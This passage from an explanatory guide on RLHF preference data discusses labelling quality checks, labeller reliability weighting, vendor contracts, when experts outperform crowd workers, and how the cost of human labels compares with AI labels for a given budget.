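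OpenAI had plenty of posts and could easily generate summaries, so it spread its labels across many comparisons. NVIDIA wanted a small public dataset that recorded how strongly people preferred one response to another. Neither tested the other's method on its own data, but the arithmetic favours OpenAI's approach for ordinary training comparisons.

### Which checks catch which errors?

Few projects test their quality checks one at a time, and many hardly report them, so the evidence for most checks is indirect. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often omitted how researchers trained and paid annotators, how they resolved disagreements, and how much annotators agreed.

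**Written guidelines** are the main defence against shared errors, because they can rule out a bad shortcut before anyone learns it. The copying problem of 2019 arose from a gap in the instructions. In HelpSteer2, annotators needed to know whether coherence included earlier turns and how to rate an answer to an unclear request. Teams usually discover such gaps only when labelling starts.

A **calibration batch** reveals disagreements early. Everyone, including the researchers, labels the same small set, and the team discusses where the labels differ and revises the guidelines before buying labels in bulk. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) used a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Calibration can't correct an error that the researchers share with the labellers, and when specialists and crowd workers disagree, more discussion among crowd workers may not help.

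**Hidden test items** are comparisons with known answers, mixed in with the real ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that test items should have clear answers and look like the other comparisons. They propose choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They suggest having experts check the selection, which would also reduce the risk of testing labellers against the reward model's mistakes.

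An experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific compared realistic test items with obvious attention checks that told people which option to select. The difference in accuracy on ordinary questions between people who passed and people who failed was larger with the realistic items. Scale found in 2019 that test items can become recognisable over time. Its items came from the original model, so they stood out once the policy's responses had changed.

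**Expert audits** require checking many labels, because even a careful labeller often disagrees with an expert on close comparisons, which makes carelessness hard to spot. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four public datasets, an auditor would need to check 100 to 500 labels per person to tell a careful labeller from a somewhat careless one. If each person produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit could mean redoing 10% to 50% of them.

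They suggest **repeating questions** to the same labeller instead. In their model, a labeller pays attention to a share η of the questions and guesses on the rest. When the labeller pays attention both times, the answers still differ with probability δ/2. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a labeller who always pays attention gives the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions does so 86% of the time. If an attentive labeller agrees with an expert 72% of the time, guessing on a fifth of the questions lowers that rate only to about 68%. On these assumptions, detecting carelessness takes about a tenth as many checks with repeated questions as with expert answers.

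Repeating questions catches careless labellers but not biased ones, because someone who always chooses the longer response will be perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the responses the second time also catches people who favour one position. NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although the second responses may have been slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using inconsistency to test whether people have a real preference to record.

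### Weighting labellers by reliability

A team with several labels per comparison can estimate who is reliable without knowing the right answers. The classic method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works in rounds:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guesses.
3. Work out new probabilities for each answer, giving more weight to reliable labellers.
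4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With two options, a labeller who is right with probability a gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one very good labeller can outvote five weak ones.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference data in which labellers choose A, B or a tie. The method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so it can identify someone who calls too many comparisons a tie. It drops comparisons that it classifies as ties and gives more training weight to those on which reliable labellers agree. An evenly split comparison still keeps about half the weight of a unanimous one, which fits OpenAI's finding that weak labels are worth using. Huang and colleagues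 report that their method beat standard ways of training a policy directly on preferences.

The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels on each comparison, which the earlier arithmetic makes hard to justify for training data. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating reliability while the model is learning. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

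P(label) = β × P(model's prediction) + (1 − β)/K

Here K is the number of options and β is the labeller's reliability. A labeller whose labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else gets a low β and little influence. This works even if each item has only one label, provided the team recorded who labelled what.

On Wikipedia comments that workers had classified as personal attacks or not, REALM raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with one label per comment. With every available label, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority vote. Ghiasvand and colleagues built this dataset from the 150 best and 150 worst workers, so REALM would probably help less with a normal workforce. On another dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, it made almost no difference.

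The method was tested on classification, not on preference pairs, and its reliability estimates were weakest when there were only two options. On one such task, it estimated the reliability of a labeller who was right 90% of the time at 28%. It still ranked the labellers correctly, so its estimates could help a company decide whose work to review, but the company shouldn't base pay on them.

Both methods treat unusual labels as unreliable. If most labellers share a bad habit, the careful minority will look unreliable. People with legitimate but uncommon tastes will also lose influence. A team should read some of the cases where a labeller disagreed with the others before reducing the weight of that person's labels.

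### Pay, and labellers who use AI

Paying per comparison rewards speed, which encourages shortcuts such as checking for copying. OpenAI paid by the hour in 2020. Companies can also pay a bonus to anyone who passes a quality test, but labellers may do just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, the company loses money because it can't observe effort directly. If it checks n labels, that loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and to 1/n with steadily rising pay. Four times as many checks would cut the loss by a little more than half with the bonus and by three-quarters with rising pay. These results are theoretical, and the Prolific experiment compared types of test question, not types of pay.

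Labellers can now also paste a comparison into a chatbot and submit its choice. The company then pays human prices for AI labels, and if several labellers use the same chatbot, its biases look like human consensus. The usual checks are bad at catching this because a good chatbot will pass most test items with obvious answers and make fairly consistent choices on repeated questions. Agreement between labellers may even rise.

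Other checks may help catch labellers who let a chatbot choose for them, though their effectiveness is less certain than that of hidden test items. A team can look for long comparisons that a labeller finished faster than anyone could read them. It can also include test items on which trusted people and popular chatbots are known to disagree, and look for labellers who consistently side with the chatbots. It can collect written reasons for each choice, as NVIDIA did, so that reviewers can question them, although a chatbot can write those too. The team should specify exactly which tools labellers may use, since some projects, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, have let them use AI tools.

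### How a vendor contract works

Most teams buy human labels from a vendor that recruits and manages the labellers. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. For specialities in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the buyer may have to book labellers weeks ahead and can't easily postpone the work if a model isn't ready.

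A typical contract lasts about six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The buyer uses the first batches mainly for calibration, checking them, training on them and sending corrections to the vendor. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. If spending is even, a $500,000 contract costs about $83,000 a week, so resolving ambiguities in a small trial beforehand could save a lot of money.

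Weekly delivery gives the buyer time to check one batch before the next arrives. OpenAI's live system of 2019 did not, and Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches for this reason. But if a team can't quickly train on a batch and measure the result, it can't tell the vendor what to change, and it may have to keep accepting labels on responses from a model it no longer trusts.

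Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the results. A buyer who plans to publish the dataset, or to recheck it later with methods such as Dawid–Skene, should negotiate publication rights and an anonymous identifier for each labeller before work begins.

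## When are domain experts worth more than crowd workers?

An expert's label is worth most when a comparison depends on something a crowd worker can't check, such as whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe. Expertise may be the wrong reason to choose a labeller for comparisons about taste or public policy.

### What the label is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs labellers might do. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

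Labellers who stand in for the designers should be good at predicting what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule them at any time. Ouyang and colleagues took this approach with InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

Labels used as evidence about facts have to come from people who know the subject. Labels used as evidence of what a community thinks can come from any of its members, provided the sample is representative. A random or representative group is also needed when labels are meant to have authority, meaning that they count because of who gave them, whether or not they are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Screening it for expertise, or removing members who disagree with the designers, would defeat the purpose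 of consulting it.

| Purpose | Example | Whom to choose | Is agreement a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who can predict the designers' choices | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion | Is it offensive to repeat swear words from a popular song? | A representative sample | No |
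| Authority | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random or representative group | No |

Instructions to labellers rarely make clear whose standard to apply. The InstructGPT instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could take "harmless" to mean what OpenAI's policy allows, what most people would accept, or what the labeller personally finds acceptable. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains why labellers agree so little.

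The proposed remedy is to label different qualities separately. Helpfulness, for example, includes correctness, which takes knowledge to judge, and length, which the designers can decide themselves. A project can then pay experts to judge only correctness, though it still has to decide how much each quality should count in the final score.

Coyne notes that people in a particular social position may recognise harms that outsiders miss. When labelling for harm, varied experience among labellers may therefore matter more than qualifications.

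### Mistakes that only an expert would notice

Experts can find errors that an answer key misses. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that judge responses to images as well as text. For its mathematics problems and its college-level questions in 30 subjects, they collected responses with the correct final answer and had three experts check the reasoning behind each one. They discarded 40% of these examples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. They didn't show the same responses to crowd workers, so it's unclear how many of the flaws crowd workers would have caught.

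Even experts needed clear instructions. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked responses down over details nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous judgements about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

Whether an expert is worth the price depends on how often crowd workers get the answer right. By the noise formula, a label that is right with probability *a* carries a signal of (2*a* − 1)². An expert who is right 90% of the time provides as much signal as four crowd workers who are right 70% of the time, or 16 who are right 60% of the time. If this expert costs five times as much per label, they are the better buy only when crowd workers are right less than about 68% of the time.

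This arithmetic holds only if crowd workers make random mistakes. If a fluent but wrong answer fools most of them, more of their labels won't help, and experts who can recognize the error are worth almost any price.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

Few public datasets contain labels from both crowd workers and experts on the same comparisons. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this dataset to measure how much the choice of labellers matters.

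With two labellers in each group, many comparisons have no majority. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a team that buys one expert label per comparison would often have got a different label from another expert. The dataset was built on the assumption that labellers within a group don't differ.

To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and they named opposite winners on 9.2%. Because these are probably the easier comparisons, Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. On the full dataset, that figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking ties.

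A second dataset, in which both groups of labelers had some claim to expertise, gave similar results. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited disagreed on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

These figures don't show that experts and crowd workers apply different standards, because two pairs from the same group would also disagree sometimes. If every labeller were right 80% of the time, independently and with no ties, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite winners 11% of the time, which is more than Jha found. A fair test would need at least four labellers from one group on each comparison, so that one pair could be checked against another, but MultiPref has only two from each group.

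The groups disagreed on many individual comparisons but ranked the six models in the same order. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

A ranking of models can stay the same while many labels change, because it depends only on each model's total wins. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If crowd workers disagree with the experts on 100 of X's wins and 100 of Y's, X still has 550 wins, even though a fifth of the labels differ.

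The models' scores also happened to be far enough apart for the ranking to stay the same. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by about two percentage points, some up and some down. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and most of the gaps were between 2.5 and 11 points. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but didn't. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, the estimated chance of at least one change is 86%, and with twenty it is over 99.9%.

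The effect of this disagreement on reward models is uncertain. Jha conjectures that a reward model will inherit it, because the model trains on individual labels, but didn't train one to test this. Random reversals should do limited damage, unlike errors that experts consistently penalise and crowd workers consistently overlook. The percentages alone can't distinguish random reversals from consistent differences.

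No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on expert labels and another on crowd labels of the same comparisons. MultiPref already has both sets of labels, so training the two models would be straightforward. Choosing a fair test is harder, because each model would probably do best on new labels from its own group. One solution would be to test both on questions with known answers. Another would be to train a policy against each and have new experts compare the policies' outputs without knowing which policy produced them.

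**AI judges agreed slightly more often with the crowd than with the experts.** Jha also had three open language models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons. Each model judged every comparison twice, once with each response first. When a model's two verdicts matched, they agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. Across the whole sample, the differences were smaller, between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the models the error range reached zero.

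Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the judges' verdicts. If that were the cause, more consistent judges should lean more, but the most consistent judge leaned least. The lean might also come from the models having learned from crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this because the training data aren't public. If the lean is real, a team that checks an AI judge only against crowd labels will slightly overestimate how well the judge can replace experts.

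### When experts disagree with one another

Paying for expertise makes most sense if experts would give similar answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether three certified psychiatrists would agree. The team wrote prompts about conditions including depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models produced 360 responses. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. They then independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

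The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses rather than differences between raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
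| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The psychiatrists' ratings had poor inter-rater reliability on every quality, including correctness, defined as agreement with clinical evidence. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD.

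Interviews afterwards suggested that much of the three psychiatrists' disagreement came from different views of good care. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would drive people away before they sought help. The third put cultural context first and held responses to a stricter standard. One of them noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

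The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. The strictest gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 163 a 2.

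These figures probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about comparisons. This version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as disagreement, but someone who rates everything a point lower than a colleague may still choose the same response from every pair. The ICC also falls when most responses are about equally good, and average ratings here were fairly high. Some disagreement would remain, though. If one response included an explicit reminder and the other only suggested seeing a doctor, the strict psychiatrist would prefer the first on boundaries, while the other psychiatrist might see no difference.

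The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that the problem exists and say other expert panels must repeat it before anyone draws broader conclusions. No crowd workers took part, so the results don't show that crowd workers would have done as well.

Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle the question. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, which is neither psychiatrist's view. In Coyne's terms, whether an AI must always remind users that it is an AI isn't purely a question of fact, so medical expertise alone can't answer it. The developer has to choose a policy, perhaps after consulting the public, and can then hire people to apply it. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each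 quality before averaging any ratings, and asking experts to state their approach before they begin.

A reward model may not reflect such disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models trained on MultiPref separated the scores of the two responses about as widely when labellers disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every labeller's choice. Training can therefore push a policy strongly towards one side of a question on which experts are divided.

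### Recruiting and paying specialists

A large project can limit its use of specialists to the work that needs them, as NVIDIA did with its public preference dataset, HelpSteer3. The team divided the dataset's 40,476 comparisons into four groups with different entry requirements for annotators (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

| Subject | Comparisons | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
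| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject |

Scale AI recruited labellers for three of the groups, and the translation company Translated recruited them for the languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them labelled each comparison. General labellers skipped any task that required them to write or understand non-trivial code. Labellers could look up facts with a search engine but could not use language models, and they wrote a short reason for each choice.

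They also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out many of the questions where a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge would matter most.

The specialists' instructions may have mattered as well as their skills. NVIDIA told the programmers to consider comments and coding style along with correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts. One trained on the general labels scored 59.5%, and one trained on the science labels scored 66.7%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style lowered the programmers' score. The three models were also trained on different prompts and numbers of comparisons, so the scores don't show whose judgement was better.

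Specialists' labels weren't noticeably more consistent either. After the team removed outliers, weighted kappa was about 0.90 for the general, code and science groups and 0.86 for the languages. But removing outliers inflates these figures, as it did for HelpSteer2.

NVIDIA's team doesn't report hourly pay, only that Scale AI sets it according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. The designers in *TASTE* earned about $90 an hour, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour through the labelling company Surge AI. At $250 an hour, if a comparison takes ten minutes, one label costs about $42 and three cost $125.

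Advertised rates vary even more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the job boards of companies that hire AI trainers. On 4 December 2026, its typical rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the company. The site's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 across all kinds of AI training work. In October, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported a higher maximum. Actual earnings may differ from advertised rates.

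The work can also be unreliable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Two days after the writer started, the project paused, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. A developer that treats experts this way may struggle to rehire them for the next batch and may lose what they learned about the task.

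Writing criteria may be a better use of a scarce expert's time than comparing responses, because a list of criteria can guide the judgement of many responses, whereas a label covers only one pair. One writer worked on a project where several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on criteria like these, because no program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good.

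### Users as labellers

People who use an AI product are another source of labels. When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, the user knows what they wanted from their question, which a hired labeller would have to guess. The labels cost the company little beyond generating the extra answer, and the prompts are ones that people actually send.

Nobody pays users to read carefully, and some will click on either answer just to move on. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the usual checks don't work on users, because a company can't plant test items among their own questions or expect them to answer the same question twice.

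Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do. If careful people choose it with probability μ, and a user pays attention a share η of the time and otherwise picks at random, then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a random clicker chooses it 50% of the time. Over 50 choices, chance typically moves a random clicker's share by about 7 percentage points, so the 24-point difference is usually visible. If both answers come from the same model, μ is 0.5 and attentive users can't be distinguished from random clickers.

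They tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, then trained a policy directly on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In four tests, this policy's win rate against the original model was 1 to 6 points higher than that of a policy trained on everyone's choices. A reward model supplied the attentive users' choices, and the other choices were random, as the method assumes. But a real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, or whose questions both models answer equally well, would also look careless, so filtering could remove people with unusual tastes or needs.

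Users are also poor judges of the answers to some of their own questions. A person who asks an AI for a safe dose of a medicine usually doesn't know the answer, so they can say which response was clearer but not which was right. Their choices are good evidence of what they like, and a developer can combine those choices with expert labels on the facts.

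## What does a fixed budget buy from people and from AI labellers?

For a few hundred dollars, AI labels are the better buy, because that money pays for tens of thousands of them but only a few hundred human labels. With larger budgets, the better choice depends on the task, and on some expert questions AI labels are close to worthless however much is spent on them.

### How an AI label is made

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, got AI labels for pairs of summaries by prompting a model. The prompt starts with criteria such as coherence, accuracy and coverage, then gives the original post and both summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". They then read off the probabilities the model gives to 1 and 2 as the continuation.

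The team asked the model twice, swapping the order of the summaries the second time because models tend to favour one position, and averaged the results. If the model gives summary A 80% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the label is 60% for A.

An AI label that puts 60% on response A gives a reward model more information than a plain choice does. Training on it moves the gap between the two responses' scores towards 0.4, the log odds of 60 to 40, while a plain vote for A only pushes the gap upwards. But the 60% reflects the AI labeller's own uncertainty, which may differ from the share of people who would pick A.

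The wording of the prompt makes a modest difference. With detailed criteria and a request to explain before choosing, the model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary comparisons, up from 76.1% with a one-line instruction. Worked examples didn't help on this task, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. Small gains can still be worth having, since people preferred summaries from a policy trained on the better prompt's labels 59% of the time over those from a policy trained on the one-line prompt's labels. This was despite the better prompt's reward model being less accurate on held-out human choices.

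Developers can also collect many verdicts on each comparison and use the majority verdict as the label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 32 verdicts on each comparison, with the responses in random order. On average, 92% of the verdicts on a helpfulness comparison agreed with the majority, as did 88% on a summary comparison. A single verdict would have produced the same label about nine times in ten, at 1/32 of the judging cost.

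Averaging repeated votes from an AI judge removes its randomness but not its biases. Extra votes can also make labels worse. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 verdicts, each with randomly varied reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect the varied reasoning was of lower quality.

### The same number of labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model that followed a short list of principles. One aim was to get rid of the evasive answers that earlier human labels had encouraged. Another was speed, since a team that changes its principles can relabel its data without hiring anyone. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The project didn't test whether human harmlessness labels would have worked as well.

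Lee and colleagues ran that test at Google a year later. They took existing comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project and Anthropic's 2022 assistant data and trained two reward models for each task, one on the original human labels and one on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then a leading Google model. They trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 against each reward model and had people judge the responses. For summaries and helpful answers, the table shows how often people preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. For harmlessness, it shows the share of responses that people rated harmless, which was 64% before training.

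| Task | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels, adjusted for length | Human labels, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant.

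The reward models trained on AI labels were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate on held-out human choices, partly because the same people supplied the test labels and the human training labels. The lower accuracy did not visibly harm the policies, which is further evidence that accuracy does not reliably predict how useful a reward model is.

Even a poor AI labeller produced labels good enough to improve the policy. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, but people preferred the policy trained with its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the largest labeller. Many of the small model's mistakes were probably close to random, in which case they would average out over tens of thousands of labels.

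The team also trained a policy without preference labels or a reward model, using an off-the-shelf model to score each response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same AI labeller. With this method, the developer pays for judgements throughout training instead of buying a dataset once. Lambert describes a later extension of AI feedback in which a model scores responses against written criteria, for tasks where no program can check the answer.

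The experiment matched the number of labels but not their cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices and a human label cost 67 cents. At those prices, 90,000 labels cost about $5,400 from the model and $60,000 from people. For $5,400, a team would have got only about 8,000 human labels, and the study doesn't show how well those would have worked.

### The same number of dollars

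Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labellers at equal cost in November 2026. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpfulness and summarisation.

The human data came from public datasets. The helpfulness data came from the general part of HelpSteer3, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and a set inferred from Reddit scores. The summary data came from OpenAI's 2020 comparisons. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played a randomly chosen persona to write each conversation or post, then wrote two responses, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the 32 verdicts.

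The team put the price of a human example at $1.30. A synthetic example cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, including the prompt and responses. The table shows roughly how many examples each budget buys at those prices.

| Budget | Human | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
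| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, then trained directly on the comparisons with DPO. Each model's score was how often an AI judge preferred its response to a reference response on 2,048 test prompts. The team ran every combination twice.

Synthetic data brought most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. Results then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Over the same range, the share of Olmo's responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, an easily checked warning sign. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

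For summaries, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first $100. Human data never matched synthetic data, even at $13,000. Small amounts of human data harmed Qwen, whose win rate dropped from 41% untrained to 20% after 230 examples. Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, which cost $7,800, to return to its untrained win rate, and reached only 53% with 12,000.

The team also split $13,000 between the two kinds of data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Averaged over two runs, no mixture beat the better of the two sources alone, and several did worse than both. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures scored 52% to 56%, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. A 99-to-1 split gives up only 100 of the 10,000 human examples, so a shortage of human data can't explain the drop. The synthetic examples seem to have interfered with the human ones, though with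 only two runs per mixture, chance can't be ruled out. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining AI and human labels on the same comparisons. Neither team tried giving people only selected comparisons to label, or training on one kind of data and then the other.

### What the result depends on

A team can buy about as many synthetic helpfulness examples for $100 as it can buy from people for $13,000. For summaries, $200 is enough. At these points on the two curves, the numbers of examples are therefore about equal, yet the human examples still do worse on summaries. Price can't explain that difference, so the synthetic examples must have been more useful for this test.

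The responses are a likely cause, because OpenAI's comparisons contain summaries from 2020 models, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, and both sets of trained models began by imitating the preferred responses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the AI and human labels covered the same responses, neither kind of label had an advantage on summaries. Banerjee's team compared two whole datasets, so its results are weak evidence of whether a person or a model judges a given pair better.

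The distinction matters because a reward model learns to rank responses, not to write them. Every model that the team trained directly on Reddit comments performed worse than it had before the training, partly because it picked up the style of a forum. But the reward models in *WorldPM* learned useful preferences from forum votes, including Reddit's. Human data could well do better if the budget experiment were repeated with reward models, particularly if people and AI labelled the same modern responses.

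The AI judge is another weak point, because another AI model labelled the synthetic data and any bias the two models share would favour that data. Banerjee and colleagues tested the judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% and 66% of the summary comparisons, while the two authors agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. That is reassuring, but with 50 comparisons each figure could be off by 12 points or more.

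The grader's instructions for summaries may also have favoured synthetic data. Before considering coverage or accuracy, the grader had to reject any summary that was longer than the post, repeated itself or included the model's planning. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Before training, Olmo and Llama won almost no comparisons, so some of the rapid early gain may come from learning to write short summaries without repetition or planning.

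**The human price is an estimate** from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful responses, which is a different job from comparing two answers. The project spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers and collected between 39,000 and 45,000 examples, depending on the count, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 each. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower price of 50 cents to $1 for a human example, and about a tenth of a cent for a synthetic one.

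But $1.30 is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because three to five people labelled each comparison. At $1.30 per person, one comparison would cost $3.90 to $6.50.

Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. The next table covers a wider range of prices. Its last column gives the cost of 10,000 human examples, the number at which human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models.

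| Price of a human example | Examples for $1,000 | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.50 | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| $1.00 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| $1.30 | 769 | $13,000 |
| $1.60 | 625 | $16,000 |
| $5.20 (four people at $1.30) | 192 | $52,000 |
| $42 (an expert at $250 an hour for ten minutes) | 24 | $420,000 |

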